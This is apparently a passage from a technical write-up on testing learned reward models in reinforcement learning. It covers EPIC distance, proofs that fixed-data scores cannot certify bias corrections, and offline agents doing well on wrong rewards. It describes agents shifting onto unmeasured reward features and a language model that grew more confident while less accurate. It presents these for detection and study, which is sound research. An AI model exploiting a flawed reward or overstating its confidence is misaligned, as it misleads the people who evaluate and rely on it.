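The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the data it learned from, but further away on the data from policy training. Its distances correspond to a correlation with the true reward of 0.91 on the first set and zero on the second. The order also reversed between the two sets when the reward learned from faulty preferences was compared with another reward. The last comparison was the only one in which the same reward was closer on both sets.

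EPIC can also miss a reward for survival. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the EPIC distance unchanged, and lists this among the changes that don't affect the best policy. That is true when runs never end, which is the case Gleave and colleagues analyse. In a game that can end early, the constant acts as a survival bonus or penalty and can change the best policy. To detect it, the experimenter can treat "game over" as a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives zero reward, and include moves into that state in the comparison.

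Later papers criticise EPIC on other grounds. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC removes shaping by evaluating the learned reward on moves unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", which would require a small distance to guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns available in the environment.

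### Training a new agent

Every score described so far is computed on a fixed set of data, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score is enough to certify that a correction removed a bias. Their result covers both accuracy on any selection of pairs and distances such as EPIC, and it holds even when the tester knows the true reward. In the proof, only the policy from which training starts changes. The reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, so the scores are identical. Yet depending on the starting policy, the correction can succeed, succeed while making another flaw worse, shift the agent onto a different flaw, or go too far and lower the true return.

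The proof concerns a one-step model of language-model training, but Mirage exposed the same underlying problem, which is that the test data may not include the states a new agent will seek out.

Lamparth and colleagues also produced such a shift in practice. They trained a small language model on a standard reward plus a length penalty, with four random seeds per setting. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged.

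Matching on survival could have a similar side effect, with the new agent exploiting a reward for smooth movement or wide exploration instead. After training, the experimenter should measure coins, survival, coverage and control, and compare them with the same measures for an agent trained on the unmatched ranking. If survival returns to normal and coverage jumps without any more coins, the bias has probably moved from survival to coverage. Even a thorough test can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test from at least two different starting policies. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift in bias.

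An agent can perform badly even when the learned reward isn't the cause. Tien and colleagues also trained on HalfCheetah, the running robot, where the policy trained on the learned reward did much worse than the one trained on the true reward. With their largest dataset, the average return under the learned reward was 816 for the policy trained on the true reward and 191 for the other. The learned reward had ranked the two policies correctly, so the optimiser was probably at fault. Scoring both policies with the learned reward is a quick way to tell a bad reward from failed optimisation.

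An agent can also succeed when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and appears to have learned the goal. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst outcome. In a coin game, the experimenter can test for this by moving the coins off the route that a player skilled at surviving would take anyway. A no-op policy and a skilled but aimless player are also worth scoring with the learned reward, since neither has to be trained on it.

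### Good policies from wrong rewards

The new agent needs to train online, by acting in the environment, because offline training, which uses only recorded runs, can produce a good policy from a useless reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several datasets for the simulated Hopper robot, the resulting policies often did much better than the policies that produced the recordings. Some beat policies trained on the true reward.

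Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms tend to be pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that might lead outside the recordings, because the recordings don't show what would happen there. Since a Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, a pessimistic agent avoids falling even if every reward is zero. In most of the Hopper datasets, longer runs also have higher scores, so an agent that only tries to stay within the recordings still runs well.

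The effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. All the HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality, and wrong rewards usually produced policies no better than copying the data. Policies trained with wrong rewards also did worse than those trained with the true one on datasets that mixed many policies for Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. A learner's history is also such a mixture, so it may be less prone to the problem, although a history in which longer runs score higher would still be suspect. CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every Walker2d dataset.

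For a test of a learned reward, this means that an offline agent may survive and collect coins because of the recordings. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They estimate how much a dataset helps by

best achievable return / (best achievable return − lowest return from the wrong rewards).

If the best return is 100 and the worst control earns 80, the result is 5. If the worst control earns 20, it is 1.25. A policy that earns 85 provides very little evidence in the first case that its learned reward follows the goal, and a good deal more in the second.

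Using recordings of equal length removes one way for an algorithm to perform well with a wrong reward, but others remain. On the expert HalfCheetah recordings, every algorithm that Li and colleagues tested reached expert-level performance with wrong rewards, because staying close to an expert's behaviour was enough.
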